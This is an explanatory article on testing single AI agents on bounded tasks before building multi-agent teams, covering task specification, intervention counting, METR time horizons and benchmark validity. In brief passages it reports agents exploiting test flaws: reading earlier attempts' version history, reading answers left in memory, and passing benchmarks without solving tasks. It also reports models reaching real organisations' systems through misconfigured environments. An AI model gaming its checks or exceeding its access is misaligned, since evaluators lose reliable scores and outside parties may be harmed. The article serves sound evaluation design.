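# Testing Single AI Agents on Bounded Tasks Before Building Teams of Agents

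## What single-agent tests measure and why they come before teams

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model reads a goal, chooses an action such as a web search or an edit to a file, receives the result, and uses it to choose the next action. Developers can combine agents into teams, where one agent might plan while others search, write or check. Common engineering advice is to test one agent first, on a task with a fixed start, end and budget, and to build a team only if the results justify it.

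### The agent and its scaffold

Researchers have never settled on one definition of "agent". *AI Agents That Matter* (2025) treats the matter as one of degree: a system is more agentic the more complex its environment is, and the more it pursues goals without instructions on how to reach them. Testing needs something tighter. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, describe an agent as four components: a reasoning policy (usually a language model), a set of tool calls it can make, a memory, and a decision function π that maps everything observed so far to the next action. If hₜ is the history at step t, one turn of the loop is

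aₜ = π(hₜ), oₜ = E(aₜ), hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

The agent picks action aₜ, the environment E returns observation oₜ, and the software appends the pair to the history. For example, an agent working on a codebase might search for "pandas", get back "Found 5 files", and see both lines when it chooses its next action. Once the history outgrows the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, the software has to cut some of the history.

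The software around the model is called the scaffold, or sometimes the harness. It supplies the instructions, connects the tools, keeps the memory and runs the loop. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that a test of "an agent" is always a test of model and scaffold together. If a developer tests an agent alone and then places it in a team with new instructions, fewer tools and a smaller budget, the model is the same but the agent is not quite the same, so the earlier test result may not apply.

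### Tasks, runs and interventions

A bounded task has a stated start, a checkable end state, a fixed set of tools and permissions, and a limit on time or cost. An example is "Make this failing test pass without breaking the others, using a terminal but no internet, within one hour." "Improve this codebase" is too open-ended to qualify.

A run is one attempt at the task. Each run produces a transcript and an outcome, which are easy to confuse. The transcript is the full record of what the model wrote, which tools it called and what they returned. The outcome is the state of the world when the run stops. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may end its transcript by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome depends on whether the airline's database contains a reservation. Because a model's output varies between attempts, a single run is weak evidence of how often the agent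 succeeds.

An intervention is anything a person does between the start of a run and its scoring that changes what the agent does or delivers, such as giving a hint, correcting a mistake, restarting a stuck agent, or making an unreported fix to the final file. Counting interventions matters because ability and independence are different properties. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) separates capability, which is how well an agent performs on benchmarks, from autonomy, which is how far it acts without its user's involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes measuring how much help an agent needs, starting with none and adding more until the agent reaches a chosen pass rate. An agent that solves most of its tasks with one hint per task may be a good assistant, but it could be a liability on a team, where its input may come from another agent that doesn't know it needs a hint.

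### Single agents and teams

A single-agent system has one reasoning loop that does all the work, however many tools it uses. Under Kim and colleagues' definition, a model that reviews and revises its own draft within that loop is still one agent. A multi-agent system, or team, has two or more agents whose outputs pass between them or get combined. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* adds that, in practice, each agent in a team has its own conversation context, and code coordinates the agents. A worker in a team therefore has only the instructions and messages sent to it, while a lone agent has its whole history, up to the limit of the context window.

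Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a summary for general readers of the research by Kim, Gu and colleagues, describe four team layouts:

- Independent workers run in parallel without communicating, and the system puts their results together at the end.
- An orchestrator with workers is a hub with spokes: one agent hands out the subtasks and combines what comes back.
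- Peers send messages directly to one another and try to reach agreement, with nobody in charge.
- A hybrid keeps the orchestrator but also lets the workers talk among themselves.

The layouts differ greatly in how many model calls they make. By Kim and colleagues' count, a single agent limited to k steps makes about k calls. A group of n independent workers, each with the same limit, makes about nk calls, plus one to merge the results. An orchestrator that sends its workers out for r rounds brings the total to about rnk, plus r calls of its own. Three workers with ten steps each, sent out twice, would therefore make about 62 calls, compared with ten for the single agent, unless the developer lowers each worker's step limit.

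### Why developers test one agent first

One reason to test single agents first is that their failures are easier to diagnose. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the mistake step as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the system to fail. For a single agent, that step lies somewhere in one chain of actions, but when a team fails, an investigator also has to work out which agent took that step and whether a worker made a mistake or faithfully carried out a bad instruction.

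Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, measured how hard it is to automate finding the cause of a multi-agent failure. They collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, annotated with the responsible agent and the decisive error, and tested three automated methods. The best results were 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. Those figures come from the models of early 2025, and current models may well do better. Some of the difficulty doesn't depend on model quality, though. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that human annotators can reasonably disagree about which step caused a failure because they start from different ideas of the right strategy.

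The study behind the 14.2% figure used only team logs, so it does not show how much easier it would have been to find the mistake in a lone agent's log. Mistakes can be hard to find in any transcript of several hundred steps. A single-agent test does eliminate the question of which agent to blame, but finding the mistake still requires reading the transcript. Anthropic recommends reading transcripts routinely, partly because an apparent failure sometimes turns out to be a valid solution that the scoring code rejected. It is much better to find that kind of fault before five agents share the same scoring code.

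The single-agent result is also the baseline for any later team. Google Cloud's *Agent Architecture*, a design guide for developers, recommends first trying to fix a single agent's failures with better instructions, tools or callbacks (pieces of code that run at set points in the loop). Developers should split the work among several agents only if those fixes run out and the failures come from overlong instructions or roles that differ too much. They need the prototype's score to tell whether the team does worse than the single agent, which the guide describes as a sign that the architecture was never the problem. The baseline must also be fair. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) argues that comparing a team with one quick pass by one model mixes up the benefit of coordination with the benefit of extra computation.

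Finally, the agent under test may end up in the team, and the quality of the workers seems to matter a good deal. Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models in orchestrated teams on BrowseComp-Plus, a web research benchmark. In all three model families they tried, teams with the stronger models as workers beat teams with the stronger model as orchestrator. This preliminary experiment on one benchmark suggests that a strong orchestrator does not make up for weak workers.

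### The part and the whole

Someone deciding whether to build a team needs to know whether the agent is reliable on the part it would get in the team, and whether one agent falls short on the whole job. These questions need separate scores, though people often try to answer both with one. A high score on the part favors building a team, while a high score on the whole job is a reason not to.

Suppose a purchasing department wants a risk report on twelve suppliers. The whole job is to read every supplier's accounts, extract debts and lawsuits, and rank the suppliers. One part of the job is to read a single supplier's accounts and return the correct figures. If an agent scores 95% on that part, it looks usable as a worker, which favours building a team. If it scores 95% on the whole report, a team could add at most five percentage points and would probably cost several times as much to run,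 so the department should keep its one agent.

A team looks promising when a single agent scores high on one part of a job but low on the whole job. If the agent is weak on the part, splitting the job gives every agent on the team the same weakness, so it makes sense to fix the agent first.

Even the promising combination may not mean that a team would do better. Suppose the agent reads each supplier's accounts correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent of one another. It then gets all twelve right in 0.95¹² of its runs, or about 54%. Suppose also that the department accepts a report only when all twelve are right and, for simplicity, that the ranking never goes wrong. A lone agent that scores around 54% on the whole job is then making errors at the same rate as it does on a single supplier. Twelve separate workers with that error rate would also score 54%, unless somebody checks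 their work. But if the lone agent scores 25%, something about doing the whole job at once is making it less accurate. A likely cause is what Anthropic calls context pollution, where material from one subtask clutters the model's context for the next. Separate contexts might well help with that. The department can only tell these two cases apart if it has tested the part and the whole separately.

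A low score on the whole job does not guarantee that a team will do better, either. Kim and colleagues ran lone agents and orchestrated teams on the same benchmarks and averaged the success rates over several models:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | One agent | Orchestrator with workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Entry-level financial analysis | 0.349 | 0.631 |
| Terminal-Bench | Work on a computer's command line | 0.344 | 0.278 |
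| PlanCraft | Planning in Minecraft | 0.568 | 0.282 |

The lone agents did almost equally badly on the first two benchmarks, but the team nearly doubled the score on one and lowered it on the other. The size of that drop is uncertain because the Terminal-Bench figures rest on only 20 tasks per configuration. Kim and colleagues think the structure of the work best explains the difference. Financial analysis splits easily into parts, such as regulatory news, company filings and operations, which separate agents can research at the same time. Crafting an item in Minecraft is a short sequence in which each step depends on the one before, and the orchestrated teams broke it into pointless subtasks, such as sending one agent to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

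A high score on a single-agent test does not guarantee a good team either. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) gives one model a complete problem, then gives two copies of the same model half of the information each. The model's ability and the total information are the same in both conditions, so any drop in performance comes from having to coordinate. The paper finds a drop in the vast majority of the combinations it measures. Some teams also contain a component that tests of individual workers do not cover. Microsoft (2025), in a post for developers, describes the router, which decides which agent receives a query, as the main accuracy bottleneck of its entire multi-agent system. Even a worker that passes all its own tests cannot answer a query that the router sends elsewhere. Only runs of the team itself can measure losses like these.

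### Advice, not a law

"Single agent first" is engineering advice, not an established law, and the evidence for it is of mixed quality. Anthropic bases its version largely on experience with customers, some of whom spent months building elaborate teams of agents before finding that better prompting of one agent worked just as well. These are a vendor's recollections, with no count of the projects in which teams did better. Anthropic also expects its rules of thumb to change as models improve.

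The controlled studies are more careful, but they compare finished systems, not developers who tested a single agent first with developers who skipped that step. Their numerical rules also may not hold in other settings. Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks, but the statistical term behind that exact figure is no longer significant once they correct for having only six benchmarks. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the 45% rule on simulated customer-service conversations. In the two cases where the rule predicted a gain for the team, the team did worse than the single agent by 13 and 22 percentage points, although the team's orchestrator had to plan without seeing the tool descriptions, which probably contributed to the losses.

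The main reason to test a single agent first is that it takes much less work than building a team, and the result is useful whether or not the team is built. The case for testing first is weakest when the job is already divided, for instance because two companies won't show each other their records. A single agent can then do the whole job only in a rehearsal with invented data, so developers have to rely mostly on testing an agent on its part of the job.

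## How a task is bounded so that it can be tested

Suppose a company's developers want to test whether an agent can fix a broken build. (A build is the automated process that assembles a program from its source code and runs its tests.) A manager could ask a colleague to fix it without further instructions, because the colleague knows where to save the change, wouldn't delete the failing tests, and will ask if something is unclear. For an agent test, someone has to write these expectations down.

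The table gives a full specification for a repair job of this kind. The company, the program and all the numbers are invented.

| Part | Build-repair task (invented) |
|---|---|
| Instruction | The build of the invoicing program has failed since the upgrade of its date library. Make the program work with the new library and commit the change to the branch named "repair". |
| Starting state | A fresh copy of the code repository at one fixed version, in an isolated container. Of 214 tests, 211 pass and 3 fail. |
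| Tools and permissions | A terminal and a text editor. The agent can read the whole repository and commit to "repair", but not to the main branch. It has no internet access; every package it needs is on the machine. |
| Required end state | On a clean copy of "repair", the program builds and passes all 214 tests, plus 12 hidden tests that try the same functions with other dates. |
| Forbidden actions | Editing, deleting or skipping tests; changing the build settings; going back to the old date library. |
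| Budget | 60 minutes and $10 of model use. |
| Stopping rule | The run ends when the agent declares that it has finished or hits either limit. The latest commit on "repair" counts. |
| Reference solution | A nine-line change by an engineer that passes all 226 tests. |

The agent sees everything except the hidden tests and the reference solution.

### What goes wrong when a part is missing

A good agent can fail a vaguely worded task by guessing wrong. Anthropic suggests asking whether two experts, judging separately, would agree on whether a result passes. It also describes a problem from an audit of Terminal-Bench. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests look for it at a particular path, the agent may fail through no fault of its own. In the build task, an agent that didn't know the branch name could repair the program correctly, commit the change to the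 wrong branch, and fail.

Instructions that don't match the scoring can favor the worse agent. In several tasks, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, told agents to reach a stated score but passed only those that exceeded it. According to Anthropic, models that ignored the stated goal got better results than models that followed it.

The starting state has to be the same for every run. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history of earlier attempts. In the build task, a leftover "repair" branch would give away the answer. Leftovers from earlier runs can also cause failures unrelated to the agent, for instance by filling up the disk so that several later runs fail together. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, avoid both problems by copying the task's files into a new folder for each run. They can't do the same for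 their web research tasks, which use the live web, so their scoring code tolerates some variation in the answers.

Missing tools can make a task impossible, for example when the build needs a package that isn't on the machine and the agent has no internet access. But an agent with too many permissions might download somebody else's fix or do real damage, and telling it to stay offline does not disconnect it from the network. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured test environments had let its models reach the systems of real organizations.

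Without a required end state, the developer can rely only on the agent's claim that the build works. The agent must also be unable to reach that end state by doing nothing. τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct result is an unchanged booking, so an agent that does nothing produces the same result as one that correctly refuses. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returned only empty responses scored 38% on the airline tasks, higher than an agent built on GPT-4o.

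Permissions determine what the agent can do, while forbidden actions are things it could do but must not. The agent in the build task must be able to edit files, so it could also delete the three failing tests. If nobody has forbidden this, people can argue afterwards about whether the run succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 produced a similarly arguable result in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. It found a loophole in an airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution, but it failed the test as written.

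The budget makes scores comparable. An agent that repairs the build for $80 isn't obviously better than one that runs out of money at $10. A later comparison with a team will need the same limits. But if the budget is too tight, the developer will be measuring speed, so METR checks after its runs whether the model had enough tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

The stopping rule determines which version of the work counts. In Khanal and colleagues' tests, a run ends when the agent calls a finish command or reaches its step limit. Without a stopping rule, an observer has to decide when to end the run and may be tempted to do so right after a good commit.

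The reference solution proves that the task can be done and that the scoring code accepts a correct answer. It also helps show whether the task is at fault when agents do badly. Anthropic says that when a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is usually broken. In the build task, the developer should confirm that the engineer's nine-line change passes and that an untouched copy of the repository fails. The second check takes a minute and would have exposed the fault in τ-bench.

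### Measuring length in human time

A budget limits the resources an agent can use, but researchers usually measure a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. METR used this idea in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) to define its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. This is how long skilled people need for tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate.

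METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page updated as METR tests new models, describes how METR measures the time humans take. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks with generally the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. If three engineers repaired the invented build in 25, 40 and 64 minutes, the task's length would be the cube root of 25 × 40 × 64, or 40 minutes.

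The agent then gets six runs at each task, within a token and time limit. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, using the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. One way to write such a curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2 whatever the value of β. With a horizon of two hours and β = 1, the curve predicts success on 80% of runs at half-hour tasks and 20% at eight-hour tasks.

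A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours; METR says agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone choosing an agent for a particular job needs to know which group that job is in, and can't learn this from the horizon.

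The people whose work METR times are also new to the code, so they are slower than the staff who work on it every day. An engineer who knows the invoicing program might finish the 40-minute repair in ten minutes.

METR defines a long task as a coherent unit that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour math problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Likewise, reading the accounts of twelve suppliers is one short task done twelve times, even if the whole job would take a person days. This matters when planning a team of agents, because a job can be far longer than an agent's time horizon and still consist entirely of parts that the agent does well.

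### How far the scale can be trusted

To measure a model's time horizon reliably, a suite needs enough long tasks that the model fails. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) says the tasks in the original suite take humans between one second and 16 hours. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Soon afterwards, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger suite as nearly saturated, meaning the strongest models were running out of tasks they couldn't do. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If a model fails very few of the long tasks, there is little data to show the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%.

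METR has since tried to fix this with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update to its measurements published in November. The update adds tasks that are far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The latest figure comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which relays a report by The Information that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That figure is third-hand, and Faisal adds that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates rather than measurements of people doing the tasks.

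*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis with mostly AI-written code, found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend looks much more reliable than the current value. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had put stronger people on the harder tasks, which might change the trend too.

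The time a task takes a human is also an uneven guide to its difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose close to linearly elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If the same pattern holds for a company's own work, cutting a worker's part from 30 minutes to five may barely make it easier.

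Khanal and colleagues record the expected number of tool calls for each task separately from the time it takes a human, because their pilot study found that the two can diverge widely. Developers who plan to use horizons to decide how large each part of a job should be would benefit from doing the same.

### Checking the tasks for faults

Zhu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of validity, and a task that lacks either can mislead. A task has task validity if every agent with the ability being tested can succeed at it and no other agent can. It has outcome validity if the scoring code passes every successful result and no others. The idle airline agent showed a lack of task validity, because it passed without knowing any ticketing rules.

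The Agentic Benchmark Checklist turns these definitions into specific checks. For the task itself, developers should state the exact versions of tools, make sure outside services are available and won't block the agent for making too many requests, and halt the test if a service goes down. They should clear anything left over from earlier tasks before starting a new one, keep the correct answers out of the agent's reach, and freeze the environment when they release the benchmark. KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write code for graphics processors, left correct answers in the processor's memory, where an agent's code could read them.

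Under the checklist, developers should also verify the answers and the setup, preferably write a program that solves the task automatically, and look into odd results from pilot runs. For example, easy tasks that agents keep failing may be impossible, and if agents succeed only on the hard tasks, those may have a shortcut.

The checks on outcomes depend on what the agent produces. For text answers, the scoring code should accept equivalent wording, account for negation, and reject a response that lists every possible answer. For code, people should review the tests and measure how much of the program the tests run. Random test inputs have to be capable of exposing errors. For example, if a function should turn every negative number into zero, testing it only with negative numbers won't show whether it handles positive numbers correctly. If the task changes a database, the check should accept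 every correct final state and also examine records that the agent had no reason to change. Where developers can't satisfy an item, the checklist includes guidance on interpreting and reporting the scores.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had limitations in how they reported results. On SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, an agent could score 100% without solving any tasks. KernelBench overstated success by 31 percentage points because its random tests missed too much, and WebArena, a set of browser tasks, overstated it by 5.2%. Developers may have fixed some of the benchmarks since these 2025 findings, but a company's private tests could easily have the same faults.

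Faulty tests can make scores too high or too low, and both faults have been found in SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark asks agents to resolve reported problems in real software projects, and people had already checked its tests by hand. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that some wrong repairs still passed, enough to make 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect. OpenAI's February 2026 audit covered 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of those problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct repairs.

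A developer may put an unreliable agent into a team because a test passed bad work, or build a team for a job that one agent already does well because a test failed good work. Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing published research, which might have made a team look like a sensible next step. An Anthropic researcher then found that the scoring code rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. After Anthropic fixed these faults and gave the model a less restrictive scaffold, it scored 95%.

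A faulty task distorts the score more when the test set is small. Anthropic's practical advice is to start with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, but in a set of that size one faulty task can shift the score by two to five percentage points. The build task above would satisfy most of the checklist, but nobody has measured how much of the invoicing program its 226 tests cover.

### What bounded tasks leave out

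In ordinary work, goals are often unclear, conditions change halfway through, and other people have to be consulted or persuaded. Bounding a task removes most of these difficulties. METR calls its own task suite much "cleaner" than real work. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

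Recent internal figures from OpenAI support the same conclusion. Its agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to the Russian-language news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Those rates are low given that METR estimates OpenAI's model can handle tasks that take a person around a working week. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differ and METR times people who are new to the code. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. Still, these differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

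Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is large and growing. By his estimate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart at 80% success are 33 times longer than those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times longer than those on Google's. These multiples depend on his adjustments. One of them raises OpenAI's result to allow for researchers who gave agents ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, although handling ambiguous requests is arguably part of the job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI, a research organization, tried six models on its own staff's work and that none met its standard for an employee.

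Some of this messier work can be bounded, but scoring it is slow and depends on human judgment. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task with a clear start and a definite product, and had its staff score the results. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. Faisal notes that METR has only a few such tasks, too few to predict how fast models will improve at them.

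The defense of bounded tests is that they support narrow claims, which are often what a developer needs. Naam allows that the charts may be correct about the benchmarks behind them, but he objects to reading them as forecasts of real work. The OpenAI figures show why a narrow result can be useful. Its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. A company that wanted an agent for monitoring would learn little from an average of the two.

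This defense works best when the agent's real assignments will resemble the test. In a team they may not, because another agent may write the instructions badly. Developers can add some of this mess to the test, one piece at a time. In one variant of the build task, the instruction could say only that the build is broken. In another, a colleague's commit could change the code halfway through the run. In a third, the build could fail because a server is down, and the right response would be to leave the code alone and report the cause. The scoring would have to require that report, or an agent that did nothing would pass again.

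An agent that reliably repairs the original build has shown that it can fix that kind of fault in that repository when the instructions are clear and nobody else is changing the code. That could be enough to give it the same job in a team, if whoever assigns the work, human or agent, writes equally clear instructions.

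## What counts as completing a task without human intervention

The build-repair agent could pass all 226 tests and still have needed help. An engineer might have told it which file to look at, or fixed the last error before the tests ran. Either would be an intervention because it affects the work between the start of the run and its scoring. Writing the instructions beforehand and watching the agent without touching anything don't count as interventions.

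Some interventions rule out a claim of unassisted completion, while others matter only for certain claims.

| What the person does | When | Example in the build task | Is the completion still unassisted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a question | During the run, when the agent asks | "Invoices use the customer's local date." | Depends on the claim |
| Approves an action | During the run, before the action | Lets the agent rewrite a large file | Depends on the claim |
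| Corrects course | During the run, unasked | Says that the fault is in another file | No |
| Rescues or restarts the run | During the run, once the agent is stuck | Breaks an endless loop and starts again | No, unless a rule set in advance required it |
| Chooses the best of several outputs | After several runs | Picks one of five repairs | Not for a single run |
| Repairs the result | After the run, before scoring | Fixes the last failing test | No |

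An agent has not completed a task without human intervention if a person corrects its course or repairs its result, because the person has done part of the work that the test is supposed to measure. This applies to any repair, however small, because even a one-character fix may be something the agent couldn't work out.

If a person answers the agent's question, the company can't claim that the agent worked alone, but it may still be able to make a narrower claim. For example, if the accounts office tells the agent which date format customers expect, the company can still say that the agent repaired the build without a programmer's help. Similarly, the company can claim completion "with approval only" if a person approved what the agent already planned to do, but not if the person refused, because a refusal makes the agent do something else and therefore counts as a correction.

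Restarts are a problem because people tend to restart the runs that are going badly. If the developer decides beforehand that every run restarts once after ten minutes without output, software can apply that rule as part of the scaffold. The developer can also discard runs that crash because of a faulty machine, but should do so under a rule written in advance rather than case by case after seeing the results.

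If an engineer chooses the best of five repairs, the claim changes from "the agent repairs the build" to "one of five attempts works, and an engineer can tell which". That may be useful, but it takes five runs and an engineer's time. A program could choose instead, using only the tests that the agent can see. The five runs and the program would then form one larger agent that needs five times the budget.

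### Finding the least help an agent needs

A list of interventions shows what help an agent had, but the agent may not have needed all of it. The assisted evaluation in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* is designed to find the minimum. It places agents on five levels, according to the role of the user:

- At level 5, the user is an observer, who can read the activity logs and shut the agent down but do nothing else.
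- At level 4, the user is an approver. The agent makes its own plan and turns to the user only when something blocks it, such as a missing password or an action that needs consent.
- At level 3, the user is a consultant. The agent still does the work but asks for advice and preferences, and the user can request changes without being able to take over.
- At level 2, the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and the work and can take over at any time.
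- At level 1, the user is an operator, who runs the whole job and calls on the agent for help.

The developer chooses a pass rate, T, that the agent must reach. In the first round the agent works alone, and if it reaches T on all the main tasks, it is a level 5 agent. If it falls short, a user can give the kind of help allowed at level 4 in the second round, and more help in each later round. The user logs every contribution. Once the agent reaches T, the developer uses the log to assign the level.

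Suppose T is 80%, and the build-repair agent passes 60% of its runs alone, 70% with approvals and 85% when it can also ask for advice. This puts it at level 3. If T were 60%, the same agent would be at level 5, so a level means little unless the developer also states T.

The procedure is time-consuming, because placing an agent at level 1 takes five rounds. With 20 tasks and six runs of each task per round, that would be 600 runs, 480 of them with a user on standby. If a run takes 40 minutes, a user has to be available for 320 hours. To reduce this time, the paper suggests starting at the level where the developer expects the agent to be, then giving it less help if it passes and more if it fails. A developer who starts at level 3 would need at most three rounds.

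This shortcut works only if more help never lowers the score, which may be false. The paper notes that users could introduce errors when the material is too complex for them. The result also depends on who is available to help, since a senior engineer will probably get an agent past more obstacles than a new recruit would. The paper only sketches the procedure and reports no trial of it, so it doesn't show how much levels vary between users.

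The paper defines autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to work without its user, but its test measures how much help the agent needs to pass. An agent instructed to ask before every commit would stall in the first round even if it could do the whole repair alone. Developers should check for instructions like this before concluding that a low autonomy level reflects weak ability.

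The paper counts other agents as possible users, which is useful for teams. A level 3 worker needs good advice from its orchestrator, and if the orchestrator can't give it, the worker's assisted score predicts little about how it will do in the team. The paper also warns against using only one kind of agent, because level 1 agents would all wait for instructions, while level 5 agents might communicate so little that the team is hard to steer or debug.

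### Measuring the help an agent had

Four measures cover most of what a developer needs to know. The first two are the share of runs with no intervention and the average number of interventions per run. The third is the time from the start of a run to the first intervention. The fourth is human minutes per completed task, which is all the time people spent on interventions, including in runs that failed, divided by the number of runs that passed.

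Here are ten invented runs of the build-repair agent, with an engineer nearby. None of them broke a rule.

| Run | What the engineer did | Human minutes | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | Nothing | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | Minute 12: answered a question about date formats | 2 | Yes |
| 4 | Nothing | 0 | No |
| 5 | Minute 20: pointed to the right file. Minute 41: explained a time-zone rule | 9 | Yes |
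| 6 | Nothing | 0 | Yes |
| 7 | Minute 8: approved the rewriting of a large file | 1 | Yes |
| 8 | Minute 30: restarted the agent. Minute 45: suggested another approach | 14 | No |
| 9 | Nothing | 0 | Yes |
| 10 | Minute 38, after the agent had stopped: fixed the last failing test | 16 | Yes |

Eight of the ten runs passed, but only four (1, 2, 6 and 9) were unassisted completions. Five runs had no intervention, but one of these, run 4, failed. A developer who reports five in ten as the success rate would overstate what the agent can do alone.

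The success rate depends on how much help is allowed. It is 40% with no help, 50% if approvals are allowed and 60% if the engineer may also answer questions. Allowing corrections brings it to 70%, and allowing repairs brings it to 80%. Any of these figures could be reported as "the agent's success rate", so the report has to list the kinds of help allowed.

These percentages are no substitute for an unassisted evaluation. Run 3 might have passed even if the engineer had refused to answer, but the log doesn't show whether it would have. Finding out requires runs with nobody available to help.

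There were seven interventions, or 0.7 per run. A one-minute approval and a sixteen-minute repair each count as one intervention, so the count is best read alongside the minutes people spent. It also includes interventions unrelated to the agent's ability, such as a person changing the requirements halfway through.

In the five runs with an intervention, the median time to the first one was 20 minutes. This figure excludes the five runs without one, so it makes the agent look more dependent on help than it was. A fairer summary is that eight of the ten runs either finished or reached 15 minutes without help.

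The engineer spent 42 minutes on interventions, or 5.25 minutes per completed task. An engineer who knows the program might do the whole repair in ten minutes, so the agent appears to save nearly half that time. But somebody should probably read the agent's code before the company uses it. If reading takes five minutes for each of the ten runs, the total rises to 92 minutes, or 11.5 per completed task, which is longer than the repair might take without the agent.

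Reviewing finished code after scoring doesn't count as an intervention, so it is easy to overlook. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic as Claude produces more code. Developers should therefore record review time separately.

### When an agent is right to ask

A low intervention count can mean that an agent guessed when it should have asked. Suppose the instructions for the build task leave out the name of the branch. One agent asks for it and another guesses. The second agent finishes with no interventions, even if it commits the repair to the wrong branch. If developers choose agents by intervention count alone, they will favour the ones that guess.

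Agents stop for many reasons, and only some reflect a lack of ability. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude most often stopped itself to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops) or to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%). Vague or incomplete requests accounted for 13% of stops, and missing passwords or other access for 12%. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but adds that some of the questions may be unnecessary or badly timed.

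A properly bounded task gives the agent the access and information it needs, so a question from the agent suggests a fault in either the agent or the task. To find out which, the developer can ask two engineers whether the answer was in anything the agent could have read. The agent asked needlessly if it was, and the task needs fixing if it wasn't. The exception is when the developer left the information out on purpose to see whether the agent would ask.

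A run in which somebody answers the agent's question is not an unassisted completion, even if the question was necessary. The developer can record a run with a necessary question as "completed after a necessary question", which doesn't penalise the agent for asking. The success criteria determine how to treat a run that ends with the question.

### Simulated users

The standby user in an assisted evaluation can be another AI agent, which makes 480 assisted runs much cheaper. But if only help from a person counts as an intervention, a simulated user could dictate the entire repair and the run would still count as having no interventions.

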